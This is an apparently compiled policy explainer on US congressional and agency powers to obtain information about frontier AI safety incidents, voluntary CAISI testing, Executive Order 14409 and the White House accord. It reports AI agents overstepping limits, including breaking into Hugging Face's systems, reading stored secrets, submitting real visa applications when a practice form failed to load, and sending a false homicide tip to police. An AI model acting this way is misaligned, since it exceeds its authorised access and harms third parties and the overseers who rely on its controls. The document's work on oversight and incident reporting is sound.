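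Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is in line to lead the House Science Committee. The committee oversees the federal science agencies, so it is a natural place to ask about CAISI. Lofgren named AI as one of three legislative priorities but acknowledged that politics could complicate it, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), an AI-written article that cites Spectrum News, predicts that Maria Cantwell of Washington will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee and concentrate on AI.

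Oversight of AI companies will have to compete with other subjects for the new chairs' attention. On 3 December, Speaker-designate Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force to coordinate oversight across committees. *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026) describes the task force's subject as corruption in the executive branch. Several committees are already interested in the Nvidia affair. But Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups also intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An employee with dated evidence of an undisclosed incident should find Congress more receptive in January than in September.

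### A select committee or a caucus

The House or Senate can create a select committee for a particular subject and decide whether the committee can issue subpoenas and write legislation. A select committee on AI would give employees an obvious place to call, and it could hire a few technical specialists whom a dozen committees would otherwise compete for.

A new committee has supporters and opponents in both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was pushing for one in early 2025 and told Axios that existing committees feared it would take their jurisdiction (*What we're hearing*, 2025). Some incoming Democratic leaders now have the same worry. Senator Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

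The objection to a new committee is partly about jurisdiction, but it is also practical. A new committee would need months to hire staff, while the existing committees already know the agencies and write the laws. A reasonable compromise would be a select committee that can investigate and issue subpoenas but leaves legislation to the existing committees. Without subpoena power it would add little, since companies already receive many letters from Congress.

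Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen House members by the end of November. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to call on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out what happened and advise Congress.

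A caucus is an informal group and can't subpoena documents or testimony. It could move faster than a committee, and its bipartisan membership may reassure an employee who doesn't want to help one party attack the other. But its industry contacts might include executives at the employee's company. Before giving any details, an employee should agree with the staff on who may see their account.

### What an inquiry cannot do

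A congressional committee cannot order a company to stop training a model, so the House Democrats who wanted OpenAI to extend its pause could only ask. An embarrassing hearing may persuade executives to wait, or push an agency to use powers it already has. But Congress would need to pass a law to require a company to stop, and the president could veto it.

Companies can also gain a lot by delaying. A company that fights a subpoena for ten months could finish several training runs before it hands over any documents. Even cooperative companies can release documents in small batches while they negotiate over the rest.

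Privilege claims cause further delay. Lawyers often lead the investigation after a breach, and the company may then say that attorney-client privilege covers the most revealing interviews. Committees have traditionally claimed the right to reject such claims, but the Supreme Court wrote in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep such privileges. Executives can refuse to incriminate themselves, but a corporation can't. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, and usually leads to an agreement about who may read the documents.

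Complete records might not help much if nobody on the staff can interpret them. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few committee lawyers have trained a neural network. The outside specialists who examined the Hugging Face breach used AI to help analyze the records, and Casar noted that the specialists could not rule out errors in that analysis. If OpenAI had published its logs as he asked, his staff would have needed similar help to interpret them. An employee who can privately explain which log entries matter may be as useful then as when they first contacted the staff.

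## How federal agencies can demand information from a developer

Federal agencies can demand a developer's records without a vote in Congress, but only for the purposes set by their statutes. No agency has a general power to investigate AI safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information to protect consumers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to protect investors, and the president to prepare for national defense. Separate rules require some companies to report intrusions into computer systems.

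If a company refuses a demand, the agency usually has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced a demand that is within the agency's authority, isn't too vague and seeks reasonably relevant material. A company that then defies the court's order is in contempt and can face fines that grow until it complies.

### Special reports to the FTC

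Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business, practices and management. The commissioners vote on the orders and don't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to order OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors to describe their partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to report how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

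On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The orders show how much the agency can ask for, as they covered chats, texts, employees' own devices and conversations with AI systems such as Claude. The companies had 45 days to answer and had to discuss any difficulties with FTC staff within the first 14.

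The FTC often sends its questions to no more than nine recipients, because an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more the same questions. Staying under ten would hardly limit a study of frontier AI, since there are so few frontier developers.

A company that objects can petition the FTC to limit or quash the order, normally within 20 days, and the commissioners decide the petition themselves. If the company still hasn't answered 30 days after a notice of default, it owes a penalty of roughly $700 a day. That is about $250,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford, so the agency's main leverage is the threat of a court order.

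A 6(b) order would suit the case of the engineer who found a gap in a sandbox. The FTC could ask all developers how they isolate such tests, without waiting for an accident or accusing anyone. But the answers would arrive long after Monday's test.

### Civil investigative demands

The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible violations. A demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have relevant information, including an employee or outside evaluator whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

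The recipient has the same right to petition the commissioners, and usually the same 20 days. Refusing carries no automatic fine, so the FTC must go to court to enforce the demand. Recipients occasionally sue first. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech, and the FTC appealed. A developer that had criticized the administration might try the same argument, but it would need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

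Companies can mark material as confidential, and the FTC can't publish their trade secrets. The FTC can give confidential material to a congressional committee that asks for it, but must notify the company. The new Democratic chairs may therefore be able to get developers' documents from the FTC without subpoenaing the developers.

### When a safety claim breaks consumer law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

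Suppose the engineer's company has told customers that it tests dangerous models only in isolated systems. The engineer's memo about the gap would be good evidence that the claim was false. The company could reply that people don't think about how a developer runs hacking tests when they choose a chatbot. That defense would be reasonable if the customers were casual users, but less so if they were businesses that store data with the developer.

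Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so it could apply even if the company had promised nothing. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has already faulted companies for failing to secure consumers' data. People whose data is on a third company's servers can't avoid an intrusion by an AI agent they have never heard of. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and in the Hugging Face case the most obvious victim was a company.

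The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to stop and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order.

### The inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to examine their agents' behavior. The FTC had opened the investigation earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

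On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which news reports often call civil subpoenas (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. This combination of topics suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told the public with what happened in their tests.

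On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. As of early November, the FTC had not accused either company of a violation or given a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

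The inquiry shows that consumer law can apply to work on models that no consumer has used, because many of the incidents happened while developers were testing unreleased models. A developer's objection that such tests are outside the FTC's authority would probably fail, since the test records are relevant to whether the developer's public claims about safeguards were true.

According to Infobae, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their systems cause, and that logs from the incidents showed the systems following instructions. If he is right, a developer can't easily blame a model for acting on its own. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which makes it easier to coordinate its work with the FTC's but harder to present the FTC's inquiry as independent of the president. Anthropic has told investors that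 it expects to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law better known for letting the president direct some industrial production, also gives the president broad power to collect information. Under section 705, the president can demand reports, records and sworn testimony and can inspect a company's premises when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer or enforce the Act.

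Officials can use this power without suspecting a violation, but they must define the purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. The Commerce Department often uses it to survey industries. In November 2026, the department announced a joint survey with the Pentagon, covering about 500 manufacturing entities. Newsroom America lists that survey under the Act.

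A company can ask officials to narrow a demand, or refuse and contest it when the government seeks a court order. A willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a House bill that would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. Even the higher fine would be small for a frontier developer, so an executive would probably worry more about prison. Officials must keep most of the information they obtain confidential.

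### The reporting duty from 2023 to 2025

President Biden used this power for AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training very large models or intended to. The main threshold was a total of 10^26 computing operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

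Companies above the threshold had to report:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected these from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and how the company protected them
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself

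The order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to compel developers to report.

On 11 September 2024 the department published a proposed rule that would have made the duty quarterly. Companies would have had to notify the department if they were doing the covered work or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies.

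The department never finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect the reports.

Under the duty, officials would have learned about a model much earlier than under today's voluntary arrangement, where the timing is counted back from a planned release. A developer would have had to report even an internal prototype that it never meant to sell, if the training run was large enough. But with quarterly reports, officials would still not have learned in time about a sandbox gap that someone found on Friday before a test on Monday.

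It is unclear whether the rule would have survived in court. Critics objected that section 705 exists to support the government's other powers under the Act, which it was not using to order or ration AI models. The department answered that it needed to know whether industry could supply safe and reliable models for national defense. Questions about computing capacity resemble the department's ordinary industry surveys, so they seem easier to defend than a continuing duty to hand over safety results. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the Act's idea of national defense, though he mostly criticizes subsidies.

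Trump's revocation did not change section 705 itself. His administration could send developers a new survey under the department's existing regulations, without waiting for Congress.

### The December deadline

That option depends on Congress extending the Act, which had been due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft for a stopgap funding law, would move the date to 11 December. The stopgap became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept that clause, the Act had about a week left in early December.

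A few of the Defense Production Act's provisions are permanent, but *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) doesn't list section 705 among them. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a package combining another stopgap with the annual defense bill and other measures, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The package's terms were still unsettled.

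Congress will probably renew the Act again, since it has done so at least 53 times, but it let most of the Act lapse for some weeks in October and November 2025. The House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart as of August.

### What a developer must tell investors

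Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file regular disclosures with the SEC, and it lets the agency investigate anyone it suspects of misleading investors.

The first applies to Alphabet and Meta, and Anthropic moved closer to being covered on 26 October, when it publicly filed to list its shares. SEC staff review such a filing and can ask for changes. The company can't complete the sale until the registration takes effect, so one that wants to list quickly has a strong reason to answer. According to Curi, Anthropic warned in its filing that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

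Securities law doesn't require a company to disclose everything it knows. A fact has to be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. A developer could often say nothing about a worrying test result from a model still in training. But it would risk liability if it told investors that all its models had passed their safety tests.

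In an investigation, the SEC can subpoena documents and testimony from private companies too. The agency has no procedure for petitions to quash a subpoena, so a company that objects negotiates with staff or raises its objections in court. Refusing to comply without just cause is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Penalties for fraud are much larger.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached, resembles the engineer's situation. The agency alleged that SolarWinds had published a reassuring statement about its security while its staff were describing serious weaknesses. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the claim about that statement proceed. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. An employee's written warning can therefore become important evidence of fraud, but only if the SEC chooses to pursue the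 case.

### Cyber incident rules and AI agents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It will require companies in important sectors to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. A large AI developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector.

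The duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. This suggests the duty was not yet in effect for AI developers, though the article is about AI incidents generally and doesn't establish the status of CISA's rule.

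An AI agent's intrusion could count as an incident under the proposed rule, which defines incidents by the damage to a system, whoever or whatever caused it. But the company that suffers the incident is the one that has to report it. If Hugging Face were covered, it would have to report the July attack even though it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI would have to report only harm to its own systems. Its agents did read stored secrets on its own network, so it might have had something to report, but its report to CISA could have left out the attack on Hugging Face.

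If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and issue a subpoena after 72 hours without an adequate response. The Justice Department can then go to court. With limited exceptions, the law stops regulators from punishing a company based solely on a report it filed, whether voluntary or required. Information that CISA has to subpoena loses much of that protection.

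Two narrower duties already exist:

- A listed company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The SEC's definition covers harm to the company's own information systems, including systems it uses but doesn't own. An attack on a stranger's servers would not count by itself.
- Many Defense Department contractors must report an incident to the department within 72 hours if it affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it. A break-in somewhere else usually wouldn't qualify.

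A company that ignores the SEC's rule risks an enforcement case, and a contractor risks losing its contract or facing a claim that it defrauded the government. Either could argue that its incident fell outside the definition.

### The White House's demand for incident reports

The Super Intelligence Force tried to close this gap on 9 October by demanding incident reports. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but that its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted by Stan).

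A week later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to. The practices are voluntary, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

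By November the administration was offering incentives. At a White House meeting, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, hoping that companies would report more of them, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Ferguson attended the meeting, and his agency, the FTC, was then investigating two of the companies over such incidents. The task force's recommendation doesn't prevent the FTC from suing them.

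Companies have reason to fear that an honest report will become evidence against them. But a year of reduced liability would also lessen the consequences of careless testing. Congress handled this problem more carefully in the 2022 law, which protects the report but lets regulators act on evidence they find elsewhere.

Reporting alone may not explain what went wrong. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but European rules don't require an independent investigation.

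### What agencies could learn about a model in training

The table shows what the law would let each agency obtain if it asked. As of early December 2026, no known order under section 705 required developers to report their training runs.

| Fact about the model | FTC | Defense Production Act, section 705 | SEC | Cyber incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, timing and location of the training run | Yes, through a 6(b) order | Yes, while the Act is in force | Only if it bears on disclosures to investors or suspected fraud | No |
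| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Probably, but a company could challenge the demand | Same limits | No |
| A known gap in a sandbox before the test starts | Yes | Probably | Same limits | No, because no incident has happened |
| An agent's break-in at another company | Yes | Probably | Same limits | Mostly from the victim |
| Theft of the model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a listed company considers it material | Yes, if the company and system are covered |
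| An employee's written warning to managers | Yes, if it is relevant to the inquiry | Probably | Yes, if it is relevant to suspected fraud | No |
| Confidential legal advice about the model | No | No | No | No |
| A dangerous ability that nobody has tested for | No | No | No | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap. These powers cover records and what people know, so if a developer has never tested whether its model can copy itself to other computers, it has no result to hand over. An official could ask why the developer hadn't run the test, but none of these laws clearly lets the official run it. Section 705 allows inspection of premises and property, but experimenting on a model would stretch the ordinary meaning of "inspection".

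Agencies can also miss information they have the right to demand. A request for documents about "security incidents" might not cover the engineer's memo, because no incident has happened yet. If the engineer tells the FTC that the memo exists and who received it, the agency can ask for it by date. The company would still have up to 20 days to petition against the demand, and could run Monday's test in the meantime.

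## Voluntary testing and company commitments

Federal officials currently test unreleased AI models only when the developer agrees. Most of this testing goes through CAISI, the Commerce Department center that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second arrangement, which focuses on hacking ability and gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA). In the autumn, the White House obtained promises from six companies about how they would police themselves, and created a task force to recommend what the government should do next.

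### What CAISI's testers can see

The AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but neither announcement included Meta.

The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after its release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. A public chatbot may refuse to write an attack program that the underlying model could easily write. Testers who see only the refusal can't tell what someone who stole the model could do after removing its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so evaluators can use secret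 information about weapons or attack methods. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models still unreleased.

CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In a hacking evaluation, testers typically give a model a practice network and measure how far it can break in without help. They learn a lot about the model but little about the company's own precautions. If CAISI had tested the model in the engineer's example, it might have confirmed that the model was an excellent hacker, but it would not have found the gap in the sandbox.

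The developer and CAISI see the test results, and other parts of the government may too. Evaluators from several agencies can take part in a test, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The public usually sees nothing. The first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several of CAISI's published evaluations are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

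### When a model does badly

CAISI cannot delay a release or order a developer to fix a model. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do with a bad test result.

Voluntary testing can work well when the problem is easy to fix. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. It had good reason to, because they endangered its customers and fixing them did not hold up its business.

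If CAISI instead finds that a model is too good at hacking, no quick patch will solve the problem. The developer might have to restrict who can use the model or delay its release for months, and a competitor could release something similar in the meantime. It is much less certain that a company would accept such a finding voluntarily.

A bad test result may still have consequences for a developer. Officials have other powers, and in June they used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. But no published rule links specific test results to specific government responses, so neither the company nor its employees can know in advance how bad a result must be to prompt action.

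### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order in May, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, Axios reported. That draft asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

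Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model". The order defines the term by a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", not its size or cost. It tells agencies to build a classified set of tests for these capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models have reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, among others.

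Biden's reporting duty depended mainly on the amount of computation in a training run, which a company can estimate before the run starts. A test of ability comes later but is harder to evade, because a developer can greatly improve a model with further training that uses relatively little computation, and a count of operations might not reflect the improvement. However, the order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. CAISI could still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

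The framework was to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners who receive early access

For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027, officials could have it as early as 30 January. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer a week. The order has no rule for what happens if officials are still worried when the time runs out, or for internal models that a company never plans to release, such as OpenAI's July prototype.

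The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA were mainly responsible for designing all this. Under the order, they were to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI, which has the most experience of testing models by agreement, therefore has no guaranteed part in deciding which models the order covers.

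The clause that rules out mandatory licensing covers both the development and the release of models. Under another clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Since three leading developers support the order, narrow criteria look like the more immediate problem. The Service also notes that the order relies on existing funding, and that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

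### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish. That month an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of the framework's contents.

De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* on 5 August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. No official version appears to have come out by early December. The public therefore knows the order's instructions but not how the agencies carried them out. The final framework may cover more than hacking or explain what happens after a bad result, but outsiders can't confirm either.

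Before August, the government worked without written rules. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. According to De Mooy, about 100 organizations had access as approved partners, and officials had published no criteria for choosing them. She thinks the companies cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. That is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic's models had just spent 19 days offline under the export control order.

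### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September deals with what companies do themselves. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't among them. They made four commitments, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, summarizes them:

- set up robust internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do
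- create internal teams for this work
- work with independent outside auditors
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls

At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors and to announce by 31 December how their controls would monitor models and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways," CNA reported. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These plans address the kind of failure that caused the summer's incidents. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one standard or each write their own.

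The White House also has not said who will receive the auditors' findings, or what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but federal law sets their duties and regulators can punish them.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty, although the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that lied to customers about an audit. A company could avoid that risk by saying very little in public.

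Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance, on the same occasion, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The December deadlines are more consistent with Vance's position.

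### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and became Director of National Intelligence in August. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal government's personnel office.

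Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, also lists Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members of the task force. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The task force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

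The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Stan reports that the period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it on 1 February. The charter also lets the task force continue for longer or hand its work to an agency.

The charter, as the Journal described it, leaves industry with the main responsibility for managing risks. The task force is to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities". It could therefore recommend that agencies put a reporting duty into federal contracts, or use section 705 of the Defense Production Act while that remains in force, but a general duty for every developer would probably need a new statute.

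The reporting system Michael is designing should warn officials early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. A recommendation for a mandatory law is still possible, but the early signs don't suggest one.

The meeting commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is much broader than that of the June order, and the last subject could include cases where an agent escapes during a test. Employees may doubt that the president's science council will welcome their views, because Sacks, who co-chairs it, had shared posts casting doubt on Jacob Coxon's resignation.

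### Federal guidance on escaped agents

NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October that define a "control incident" as one where an agent compromises the limits its operator set through actions it wasn't instructed to take. Incidents where an outside attacker instructed the agent don't count, even if the result looks the same. Hoefer gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic had asked to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

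The practices also cover near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not cause one. Under the practices, companies should restrict an agent's network access to a short list of approved destinations and test those controls before using them. Training and testing should begin only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies should voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

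An engineer who finds a gap in a sandbox can cite this guidance in a memo. A manager would then have to explain why a scheduled test should go ahead when three federal agencies advise against running it with untested controls. The guidance is not binding, so the manager could still approve the test.

Companies can also give voluntary notice only after they detect an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false homicide tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article, by an executive at a security company, says that four developers disclosed about 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, and estimates the real number at more than 80. That estimate is the executive's own, and the company sells related services. But the delay in Philadelphia makes it quite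 believable that other cases took months to discover or are still undiscovered.

### Where an employee's warning could enter

These arrangements are all between the government and the companies, and none has a published route for employees who disagree with their employer. Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list didn't include company employees, although they could try to contribute through a public interest group.

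An employee could be especially useful to CAISI by telling its testers to ask for a newer version of a model. The developer decides which version to submit, and only its staff may know that the company has since trained the model further or is already using a more capable one. The employee would be taking a serious risk, however, because the contractor laws might not apply if the developer's only federal tie is a testing agreement. CAISI would have no duty to act, and the developer could refuse its request.

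The executive order does not mention warnings from staff. It requires "insider-risk" protections when the government gets access to a model, but these are meant to prevent leaks and theft.

Michael's reporting system could include employees without any change in the law. The government could accept reports from individuals as well as companies, and keep the individuals' names confidential. So far officials have described the system only as a way for companies to report. The October practices mention "inbound reporting channels," according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but these seem to bring information to the developer, not the government.

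The accord's auditors may be the most promising opening. An auditor has to talk to staff to understand a company's controls, and could ask the engineer privately whether any test environment has known weaknesses. This would work only if employees felt safe answering. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved contacts with METR, many will want written permission first. Companies could give it in a single paragraph letting any employee speak to the auditor in confidence, but the White House's December milestones don't include this permission.

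An employee with evidence of a crime can also go to the Justice Department's AI task force. The department announced the task force on 5 November, and it serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated targets are foreign actors, criminal organizations, fraud and other unlawful conduct, so a careless but lawful test would be of little interest to it.

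### The dispute over secrecy

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review powerful models before release, and that some technical details should stay classified. She objects that officials can currently do much as they like because nobody outside knows the rules. She wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last, how officials choose trusted partners, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn afterwards. She compares this with the export rules for encryption, which for decades stated the relevant key lengths openly while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

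Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing the tests would help attackers, because a good hacking test may contain working attacks on real software. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. Announcing that a particular model can break into power stations would show thieves which model to steal.

These are strong reasons to keep the tests classified, but they don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the maximum length of a review or the number of models that officials examined last year. CAISI has also shown that it can publish findings about a dangerous subject. The administration reportedly told it in June to stop issuing public reports, but NIST still features a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June that anyone can download. If officials can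 discuss that model in public, they could probably publish a careful summary for an American one.

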